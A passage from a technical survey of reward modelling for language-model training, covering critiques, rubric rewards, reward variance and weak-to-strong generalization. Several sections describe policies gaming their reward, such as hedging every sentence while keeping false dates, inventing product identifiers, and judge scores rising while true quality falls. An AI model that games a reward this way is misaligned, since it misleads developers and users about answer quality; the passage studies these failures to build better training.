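In both projects, the reward model's input contained the text needed to judge an answer, so it could copy its teacher by learning to read carefully and weigh faults the same way. Neither project shows what a reward model learns when the teacher's judgement depends on knowledge that only the teacher has.

A label that picks one of two answers carries at most one bit of information. The 35,000 labels in RAG-Reward therefore carry at most about 4,400 bytes, or roughly 700 words of plain text. That is too little to convey most of what o3-mini knows, even if each label concerned a different fact. The labels can easily convey a general rule, such as marking down statements that the passage doesn't support, because thousands of them repeat it. Graded labels like those of Lee and colleagues carry more information, but a score of 0.9 instead of 1 still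 doesn't give the reward model a specific fact such as a date of birth.

What the student learns instead can look like knowledge. Suppose a stronger model labels pairs of biographies purely on accuracy, and the student has the facts to check 30% of the pairs. On the other 70%, it can only use differences that it is able to detect. Perhaps the less accurate biography is the more confidently worded one in 65% of those cases. By marking down confidence, the student would agree with its teacher on

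0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 75.5%

of all pairs. It would appear to check three-quarters of them when it can check fewer than a third. A policy trained against this student could raise its score by hedging every sentence and leaving the false dates in place.

The labels can still help with facts by teaching the student to use knowledge it already has, as on the 30% of pairs in this example. They can also give it a sensible default for unfamiliar claims, as long as the labelled answers resemble the policy's. Twelve models of very different strength, including GPT-4, wrote the answers in RAG-Reward. For questions without supplied passages, a mixture like this could produce the overgenerous default that Kang and colleagues found when GPT-3.5 wrote the training answers for a weaker reward model.

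### Critiques as extra input

A critique can contain the missing fact, so that the reward model only has to compare it with the answer.

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, tested this with 5,000 preference pairs labelled by people. A language model wrote a short critique of each answer without seeing the other one. The team attached each critique to its answer, so with c for the critique the loss became

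loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen, c_chosen) − r(x, rejected, c_rejected) − m ),

where m is a margin like the one Touvron and colleagues used. The same critic also had to write critiques for the test answers, so this method needs the stronger model for every answer it scores.

The table gives accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which consists of mathematics and programming pairs. The columns are the checkpoints the team built its reward models on. Command R is the Command 35B base model after further fine-tuning, including preference training.

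| Critic | Llama 2 7B base | Command 35B base | Command R 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 71.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 43.1% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| Command R 35B | 58.8% | 78.7% | 87.9% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 66.5% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Command R+ 103B | 69.9% | 81.4% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0% | 85.3% | 87.1% |

For the two base models, stronger critics generally helped more, and GPT-4 Turbo helped most. Critiques from Llama 2 7B Chat made the smallest reward model worse than guessing. Every critic lowered the reasoning accuracy of Command R, which already had extensive preference training, but GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised its accuracy on trick questions from 73.9% to 82.5%.

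Critiques also reduced the number of human labels needed. With Command 35B as the base, 5,000 pairs with critiques from Command R+ worked about as well as 90,000 pairs without critiques. The advantage of Command R+ critiques largely disappeared by 200,000 pairs, but 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques still did better than 200,000 without critiques. However, these comparisons start from weak reward models. When trained on 5,000 pairs without critiques, both base models picked the better answer in easy chat comparisons only 20% to 25% of the time, well below chance.

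### Knowledge or added computation

A reward model that reads critiques gains the critic's knowledge and the benefit of reasoning written out before the score. Ye and colleagues argue that the reasoning accounts for part of the gain. They cite a test in which Command R+ rated pairs of answers on reasoning tasks from 0 to 10. It gave the better answer the higher rating in 6.7% of pairs when it rated them directly, and in 36.9% when it wrote a critique first. Reward models that read its critiques scored 70% to 81%.

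This comparison is hard to interpret. Random guessing would get half the pairs right, and a judge that truly chose the worse answer 93% of the time could be made very accurate by reversing its choices. The low score is probably due to ties, because the test counted a pair as correct only when the better answer had the higher rating. Writing a critique first may have reduced the number of ties rather than improved the judgement.

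The table contains better evidence, because some of the critic models had little knowledge that the reward model lacked. Command R and Command 35B share the same pretraining, so they should have nearly the same factual knowledge. Command R's critiques still raised the Command 35B reward model's accuracy by 7 points, about half the gain from GPT-4 Turbo's critiques. Written reasoning, together with whatever Command R learned in fine-tuning, can therefore improve a reward model's accuracy without adding much new knowledge.

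When Command R was both the critic and the base of the reward model, its critiques lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on reasoning and almost 10 on safety, so added computation is evidently not enough by itself. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques also lowered the reward model's scores in three of the four categories, so the long attached text may have disturbed a model that was already well trained. But they did better than Command R's own critiques by 7 to 9 points on trick questions and safety. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the benefit of critiques depends on the critic's ability. That ability could be better reasoning or more knowledge, and mathematics and programming pairs mainly test reasoning.

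More computation can also help a labeller that works alone. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), Llama 2 Chat 13B first wrote its own answer, then criticised two other answers by comparing them with its own, and then chose between them. Policies trained on its choices improved significantly on benchmarks. This procedure can bring out facts that the labeller would otherwise overlook, but it also means that the labeller judges other answers against its own mistakes. That could strengthen the preference for similar answers that Goel and colleagues measured.

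A reward model that learns to write the critiques itself no longer needs the stronger model during training. *Critique-out-loud reward models* (Ankner and colleagues, 2024), which Ye and colleagues cite as concurrent work, takes this approach. The reward model still uses the added computation, but it no longer gets facts from the stronger model. On unfamiliar subjects it may learn to invent corrections, as HaluSearch's reward model might.

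Ye and colleagues measured only static accuracy and did not train policies, so it is an open question whether a policy could learn to write answers that attract favourable critiques.

### Rubrics that contain the facts

A rubric puts the stronger model's knowledge into writing before reinforcement learning starts. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of criterion. If a criterion requires that an answer "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding", a judge can check it by looking for that explanation in the answer. The judge has to know the science if the criterion only requires a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands.

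Many questions are too open for criteria of the first kind. Someone who asks for an explanation of machine learning could get a thousand different good answers. QUBRIC therefore rewrites the question along with the rubric:

1. Four strong models, the teachers, answer the original question, and the system extracts the key points from their answers.
2. A language model writes a narrower question, set in a realistic situation, whose correct answer depends on one or two of those points.
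3. A language model compares a teacher's answer with the policy's and turns what the policy missed into criteria. Critical criteria have a weight of 3 and optional ones a weight of 1.
4. The system keeps only questions on which the starting policy passes 20% to 50% of the criteria.

The key points keep the new question answerable. One user had asked what testosterone level is safe for men. Without key points, the rewritten question asked for the limit in a particular medical guideline from 2018. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so GRPO got no training signal. With key points, the rewritten question was about an Olympic powerlifter with an unusually high test result. One criterion was to rule out natural causes, which two of the four answers did. Ten of the 13 criteria separated good answers from bad ones.

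During training, a judge decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is

0.3 × (weighted share of general criteria met) + 0.7 × (weighted share of the question's criteria met),

where the general criteria cover matters such as safety and format. If an answer meets two of three critical criteria and one optional one, it earns 7 of 10 points for the question. If it also earns 90% for the general criteria, the reward is 0.76.

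Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained a 32B Qwen policy on 8,000 rewritten questions, which raised its score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard from 71.0 to 76.5. Training with rubrics for the original questions instead lowered the score to 68.6. Training with a Skywork reward model and a length penalty gave 71.4. Without the penalty, the score fell to 25.8 because the answers grew past the test's limits.

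### Does the judge still need to be strong?

If the rubric supplies the facts, a smaller judge should work about as well as a larger one. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested this by changing the judge while keeping the questions, rubrics, starting policy and settings the same. PLawBench tests Chinese legal reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the evaluation judge for all rows, which makes these scores lower than those from the main experiment.

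| Judge during training | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The policies trained with the three judges were similar in quality. The policy trained with Sonnet had no advantage from Sonnet also being the evaluation judge. But the smallest judge had as many parameters as the policy, so the experiment does not show that a judge much weaker than the policy would work. The team also didn't repeat the comparison without rubrics, and the three policies might have been similar in quality without them too.

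A separate analysis supports the idea that judging is less demanding when the rubric supplies the facts. Four judges graded the same answers as Claude Sonnet 4. Their agreement with it, corrected for chance, averaged 0.72 on criteria that contained the needed facts and 0.61 on criteria that left them to the judge. All four judges showed this pattern, but only 59 of the 5,386 judgements involved criteria without the needed facts.

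The judges still made different mistakes. Compared with 100 human decisions, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 answers and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 13. A developer who replaces one with the other changes how strict the reward is, even if the rubrics stay the same.

The rubrics probably affected factual knowledge less than reasoning. Rewriting the questions cut the share of sampled criteria that tested a specific fact from 67% to 38%, and raised the share that tested a chain of reasoning from 6% to 25%. On PLawBench, the policy improved by 12.6 points on open-ended writing tasks but only 3.2 on case analysis that relied on knowledge. QUBRIC thus avoids part of the factual problem by asking questions that depend less on recall.

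A policy can also get worse at whatever a rubric leaves out, much as it can move its errors to details that a caption doesn't mention. In a second experiment with a shopping assistant, rubrics for individual questions raised helpfulness from 55 to 70, but they also raised the rate of invented product identifiers from 11% to 29% and of repeated recommendations from 3% to 13%. Adding five general criteria aimed at such faults cut invented identifiers to 8% and repetitions to 2%, with almost no loss of helpfulness.

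### Copying the stronger model's answers instead

A developer with access to a stronger model could fine-tune the policy directly on that model's answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) argues that this often works at least as well as AI feedback. It notes that popular training recipes used GPT-3.5 to write the fine-tuning answers and the stronger GPT-4 to give the feedback, so any gain from the feedback stage could come from the switch to GPT-4 rather than from an advantage of feedback over examples.

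They compared three ways of training each of several open base models on the same set of prompts:

- fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers;
- fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the rest with GPT-4 choosing the better answer in each pair;
- fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers.

Training on GPT-4's feedback usually raised AlpacaEval win rates by more than 10 points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers matched or beat training with feedback for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the first 10% of answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The same was true when Claude supplied both. The evaluation should have favoured feedback, because the same model gave the feedback and judged the test, using the same instructions.

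Sharma and colleagues suggest that feedback can only reinforce answers that the policy already produces. They illustrate this with a simulated choice among 100 actions, in which the teacher usually picks actions near the 80th percentile and the student near the 40th. Copying the teacher works better than learning from perfect comparisons of the student's own choices, because almost none of those choices are good enough to reinforce. This account fits their language-model experiments only loosely, because one answer in every pair came from the teacher.

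The earlier results from Lee and colleagues partly answer the objection. In their helpful-dialogue test, the direct judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, and the trained policy still beat the starting one 66% of the time, so feedback can help without a stronger model. Their summarisation result is weaker evidence against the objection, because the SFT model had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and people preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those human ones 79% of the time. Feedback may have helped mainly because the fine-tuning examples were poor, as Sharma and colleagues would predict.

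Imitating GPT-4's answers may lead a 7B policy to make more false claims, an effect that AlpacaEval doesn't measure. The answers contain facts that the policy lacks, and training on passage-based answers increased false claims in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. A fair test would train one policy on the stronger model's answers and another on its feedback, then count false claims about obscure subjects.

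The objection is also more about the value of AI feedback than the capacity of reward models, because DPO trains no separate reward model. But it still applies to rubrics. Zhang, Feng and colleagues collect answers from four strong teachers for QUBRIC, but they don't report fine-tuning the policy directly on those answers. In the rubric experiment by Bhattarai and colleagues, reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning, but the same judge supplied the reward and graded both methods.

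### Cost and inherited errors

The routes differ most in how often they use the stronger model. QUBRIC's main run covered about 7,700 questions with eight answers each, or roughly 61,000 answers. A stronger model would have to read all of them, whether it scored them directly or wrote critiques for a reward model. At five criteria per question, applying the rubrics takes more than 300,000 verdicts, so using a 32B judge instead of a stronger model saves a lot of compute. The teachers run before training and need only a few calls per question.

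| Route | When the stronger model works | Errors that reach the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scores | For every answer in training | The stronger model's |
| Preference labels | Once per labelled pair | The stronger model's consistent errors, and the smaller model's own |
| Critiques that the reward model reads | For every answer, in training and testing | The critic's, and the reward model's misreadings |
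| Critiques that the reward model writes | Once per training example | The critic's habits, and corrections the reward model invents |
| Rubrics | A few times per question | Wrong or missing criteria, and the judge's misreadings |

A wrong fact in a rubric can do more damage than a wrong label. If a teacher writes a criterion that dates a treaty to 1649 when the correct year is 1648, every judge that applies the criterion correctly will reject the right answer. Agreement between the judges won't reveal the error, because they all use the same wrong date. Using several teachers helps only if their errors differ, and Goel and colleagues found that leading models increasingly make the same mistakes.

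However, rubrics are easier for people to check. A person can read a rubric before training and compare its facts with a reference work. A direct score comes without reasons, and critiques of the policy's new answers don't exist until training is under way. Correcting one date in a rubric changes the reward for every answer to that question, while correcting one preference label changes only one example among thousands.

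## Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its static accuracy, because measuring it takes far less compute than a training run. *RewardBench* (2024) made this measure popular. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and the reward model passes if it scores the chosen answer higher.

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark only loosely predicts the quality of the policy it trains. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and RLHF results among the strongest reward models. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better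 policy on Arena-Hard, and concluded that the specific ways a reward model could be hacked mattered more.

*R-Align* (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had comparable scores on three benchmarks, using each to train a Qwen3-8B policy in the same setup. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, programming and following instructions, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

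### Errors at the top of the ranking

RLHF trains the policy to produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly, so an error that puts a bad answer at the top of the ranking matters far more than an error on an answer the policy never produces.

According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers. A reward model that ranks the best answers correctly can guide training well even if it misranks the poor ones. In an example adapted from the paper's analysis, one scorer ranks a policy's answers perfectly except that it reverses the order of the best 30%, while another reverses only the worst 30%. Both have a static accuracy of 91%, measured on random pairs. The table gives the average true quality of the answer that each would pick, as a percentile of the policy's answers.

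| Answers to choose from | Best 30% reversed | Worst 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76th | 80th |
| 100 | 71st | 99th |

With the first scorer, choosing from more answers makes the result worse.

Errors can also reach the top because the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works this out for scores that follow bell curves. Let right answers have mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones μ_w and σ_w. If μ_c is higher but σ_w is larger, choosing from more answers helps at first and then hurts. The best wrong answer's score catches up with the best right answer's at roughly

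n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

Suppose a scorer gives right answers an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and wrong answers an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.2. It ranks 76% of pairs correctly, but its turning point, n*, is only about 23. A second scorer, with averages of 0.7 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both, ranks 69% of pairs correctly and has no turning point. The less accurate scorer is therefore better for choosing among thousands of answers. A reward model that recognises some falsehoods but scores others as if they were true would resemble the first scorer.

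*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tries to improve on static accuracy as a measure by weighting each misranked pair by how much it would harm training. Some errors are harmless, and a few help. For example, scoring a mediocre answer too low can keep the policy from settling on it. Across three model families, the weighted measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

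### Scores that barely differ

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still teach slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores differ among the answers that a given policy is likely to write:

Var = E[ (r(x, y) − average score)² ],

where E is the average over the policy's answers y to prompt x. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on the distances between them.

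Suppose a policy gives three answers to a question equally often. One is correct and complete, one is correct but vague, and one is wrong. Their true values are 1, 0.5 and 0, respectively. Two reward models score them as follows.

| | Complete | Vague | Wrong | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer P | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 3 of 3 | 0.0003 |
| Scorer Q | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 3 | 0.127 |

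Reinforcement learning changes an answer's probability according to how far its score is from the average score. In a policy with one adjustable number per answer, a training step of size 1 raises the probability of the complete answer from 33.3% to 33.6% with scorer P and to 39.1% with scorer Q. The average true value rises by 0.002 with P and by 0.041 with Q, even though Q ranks the wrong answer above the vague one.

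With a KL penalty, the difference remains no matter how long training lasts. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal policy gives the complete answer 40% of the time under scorer P and 99.9% under scorer Q.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their lower bound on the time training needs to raise the true reward by a set amount is proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost entirely inaccurate one. The second proof uses the simple kind of policy in the example, and both proofs assume that training computes its updates exactly rather than estimating them from samples.

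Multiplying all of P's scores by 20 would widen the gaps between them, but it would also enlarge the noise. Real training estimates each update from a few sampled answers, and when the scores are close, the estimate can be mostly noise. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, multiplying the scores didn't change the pattern of results.

Since the average is taken over one policy's answers, the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. It may separate excellent answers from terrible ones well but give middling answers similar scores, so a policy that writes only middling answers will learn little from it. A single leaderboard therefore can't rank reward models for every policy.

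### Testing reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying how many training prompts came with the policy's own answers and how many came with other models' answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth scorer kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. The team put all the scores on a common scale.

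| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% policy's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed scorer raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models raised it more than ArmoRM did, although ArmoRM supplied the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models, and it sometimes fell. High reward variance therefore speeds up early learning, but the policy can train for longer without losing true reward if the reward model is also accurate.

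After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation is largely due to the two perfectly accurate scorers, which both have low variance, and Razin and colleagues caution that it would not hold for every set of reward models. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94.

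Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rose together across the five trained models, so we can't tell which mattered. Testing on other models' answers is risky, though, because a developer relying on UltraFeedback pairs would have picked the model with no training on the policy's answers. Razin and colleagues found that such reward models, accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's answers, trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

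A second experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several Pythia and Llama policies. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned. It did not produce the largest rise in true reward because it was too inaccurate.

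### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They tested three qualities, including factuality.

The policies were three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, and they answered ambiguous factual questions using supplied passages. The team saved reward models at many stages of training, with accuracies from 64% to 77% for factuality, 49% to 69% for relevance and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then trained policies against these reward models with PPO and used separate reward models to grade the results. For every quality and every policy size, the best result came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

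Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted. But they measured accuracy on test sets, where an overfitted model would normally do worse. Reward variance doesn't clearly explain the result either. On factuality, the best reward model gave higher scores that varied less, although the paper's later analysis describes them as more varied.

Chance and weak grading could produce much of the paradox. The team looked for the best of many combinations of reward model and training length, and most of these lie between the extremes, so a lucky result is likely to fall there too. The factuality grader was only 77.8% accurate, barely better than the best reward model under test, so a policy it scores lower may not be worse. The team also cautions that the finding may not apply beyond the one dataset, the T5 policies and the one reward-model architecture it tested.

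### Judges that reason and judges that answer at once

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied the same problem in creative writing, with newer models and many more runs. They first trained a 32B Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had more votes. This "gold" judge agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs, and they treated its verdicts as the truth from then on.

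The gold judge relabelled about 22,000 further pairs, which the team used to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At each size, the team used supervised fine-tuning to train an Answer-Only judge that gives its verdict immediately, and GRPO to train a Thinking judge that reasons in writing first. The Thinking judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the Answer-Only judge did at every size.

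Each judge then trained policies with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories per prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. The trainer discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Throughout training, the gold judge rated the policies on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The table shows the best rating reached with an Answer-Only judge minus the best reached with a Thinking judge of the same size.

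| Policy | Judge | Answer-Only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate kind of judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and the interval excludes zero in five of them. The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

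Policies trained with Thinking judges also lost more of their gains. They fell by an average of 130 points from their peak to the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with Answer-Only judges. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B Thinking judge, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

More training could also make a Thinking judge train a worse policy. A 4B judge agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the stronger policy.

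Both kinds of judge give DPO only a winner and a loser, so the distance between scores can't explain the reversal. Raychev and colleagues point out that two judges with the same error rate can still push a policy in different directions. If Δ is how much more the policy favours the better story than its reference model does, on a logarithmic scale, then reversing the label on a pair changes the gradient of the loss by

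β · ∇Δ,

where ∇Δ is the gradient of Δ with respect to the policy's weights. This term differs from pair to pair, so it matters which pairs a judge gets wrong. It also matters which pairs the trainer discards because the judge contradicts itself. The team did not measure either effect.

Making the judge larger helped more consistently than having it reason. With a 4B policy and Answer-Only judges, the peak rating rose from 1,488 with a 4B judge to 1,549 with an 8B judge and 1,719 with a 14B judge. Increasing judge size kept helping even after the judge was larger than the policy, which fits the finding in Wang's judge-hacking study that a judge's ability matters. Thinking judges improved less steadily with size, and the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B judge (1,507 against 1,451). In a curve fitted to all 16 runs, using the average of each run's five best ratings, each doubling of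 judge size is associated with a gain of 136 points for Answer-Only judges and 116 for Thinking judges. These figures are rough because the curve has six coefficients and so few runs.

Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of judge differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned, so the result can't be attributed to reasoning alone. They also acknowledge that each setting had only one run per judge, and that the intervals reflect only the sampling of comparisons, not variation between training runs.

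The most serious concern is that the gold judge may share biases with the smaller Answer-Only judges that are unrelated to writing quality, since it is also an Answer-Only Qwen3 model with the same kind of fine-tuning. When a different model, Qwen3-235B, compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred the Answer-Only policy's in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one of those settings, 94% of the Answer-Only policy's stories opened with the same line. The study is good evidence that agreement with a judge on old stories doesn't predict how useful that judge is for training, but much weaker evidence that reasoning makes a judge less useful for training.

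### The reward model's lineage

Razin and colleagues showed that the best reward model depends on the policy. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues found that this is partly because of the models that the reward model and the policy were built on. They used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, with 17 reward models. They also used reward models to pick the best of 16 answers without any training. The table shows five of the reward models. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO.

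| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking answers, but it barely improved the policy. A reward model that scored 17 points lower on the benchmark trained the best policy. With the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes, building the reward model on Llama Instruct instead of Tulu lowered the policy's score by about six points after PPO. The gap remained with a weaker KL penalty.

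Benchmark scores were still useful in two ways. Across 113 reward models, they correlated at 0.87 with the results of picking the best of 16 responses. They also identified very poor reward models, some of which the team had deliberately trained on reversed preferences. But among reward models built on Tulu and trained on suitable prompts, those that scored anywhere between about 50 and 69 produced nearly the same policy.

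The lower scores with Llama Instruct are unlikely to reflect missing facts, because Llama Instruct and Tulu 3 8B come from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ in their later training. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from their own base model or its relatives. A reward model built on Llama Instruct might therefore push a Tulu policy towards a style that doesn't suit it, though the team did not test this. If PPO's value function also started from the reward model's weights, a mismatched base could instead have disrupted training even if the reward model's scores were good.

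This complicates the plan to bring in a stronger model from another family. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model. That is sensible for general quality, but it gives up most of the benefit for facts, because a reward model rebuilt on the policy's own base loses the outside model's knowledge.

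The penalty may not apply to every outside model. Malik and colleagues ran PPO only with reward models that split text into tokens as the policy does, so they did not test one that differs more from the policy. The penalty may also not apply to judges that write their verdicts. In the rubric experiments by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 trained a Qwen policy about as well as two Qwen judges did. A developer can use an outside model's knowledge through written verdicts or rubrics, but should run a short training test before relying on its scores.

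### Accuracy on factual claims

None of these studies tested whether a more accurate reward model leads a policy to make fewer false claims from memory. Creative writing has no correct answers, so accuracy on it means agreement with another model's preferences. ArmoRM scores general quality. Chen, Zhu and colleagues did test factuality, but their task supplied passages, so it depended more on reading than on recalling facts.

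When answers are factual, high reward variance does not necessarily mean that a reward model will train the policy well, because scores can vary widely for reasons other than accuracy. Suppose a reward model adds 0.05 for a correct date and 0.30 for a detailed answer, and each feature appears in half of the policy's answers, independently of the other. The variance is then 0.023, and the date contributes less than 3% of it. The policy will learn to add detail long before it learns to get dates right.

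Existing factual benchmarks test something easier than catching the mistakes a policy makes. More than half of the items in RewardBench 2's factual section use wrong answers from models instructed to insert subtle errors. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with mistakes that models made unprompted, as a policy does. Scores on the factual section still tracked average results when reward models picked the best of 16 responses more closely than any other section's scores did, but the benchmark was less informative about PopQA, which depends heavily on recall.

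Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for picking among finished answers. Accuracy about facts is therefore still worth pursuing, provided that developers measure it on the claims the policy is making. They could do this at several points in training by checking the answers that the reward model scores highest. If the share of false claims in these answers grows while the reward rises, the policy is exploiting gaps in the reward model's knowledge, no matter how well the reward model scores on a fixed test.

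## What is left when no stronger model exists

Developers can use a stronger model to judge every policy except the strongest one. Retrieval needs no stronger model, but documents can't settle many claims. For those claims, the developer of the strongest policy can use labels from people or weaker models, or let the policy grade itself. Neither option adds facts that the strongest checkpoint lacks. At best, they get a reward model to use more of the knowledge already in that checkpoint.

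### Learning from a weaker teacher

A reward model built on the strongest checkpoint may know more than whoever labels its preference pairs. Weak-to-strong training tries to draw out that knowledge with imperfect labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI on pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. For each task, they took three steps:

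1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the ceiling.

Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

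If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 70%, the share of the gap recovered is one half. A student that only copies its teacher recovers none of the gap. The table shows the results for 22 language-understanding datasets, chess puzzles, and the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | Share recovered by plain training | What raised it |
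|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the comparisons, without the preferences |

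Reward modelling did worst, and Burns and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. Training on the comparison text first raised the share of the performance gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 points. Also stopping training at the best point brought the share to between 30% and 40%, but finding that point required correct labels, which a developer in this position would not have.

A reward model that recovers only 10% of the gap between its teacher's accuracy and the accuracy it could reach would leave most of its extra factual knowledge unused. Suppose a teacher recognises the true claim in 30 of 100 preference pairs and guesses on the rest, so it gets 65 right. A student that knows the facts behind those 30 pairs and 20 more could get 75 right. If it recovers a tenth of the gap, it gets 66 right, the same score it would get by using its knowledge on only 2 of the 20 extra pairs and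 guessing on the other 18.

The student falls short partly because it learns the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was much smaller, the student's accuracy on the ChatGPT comparisons often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) links this kind of disagreement to improvement. For regression, where a model predicts a number, it proves that

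student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

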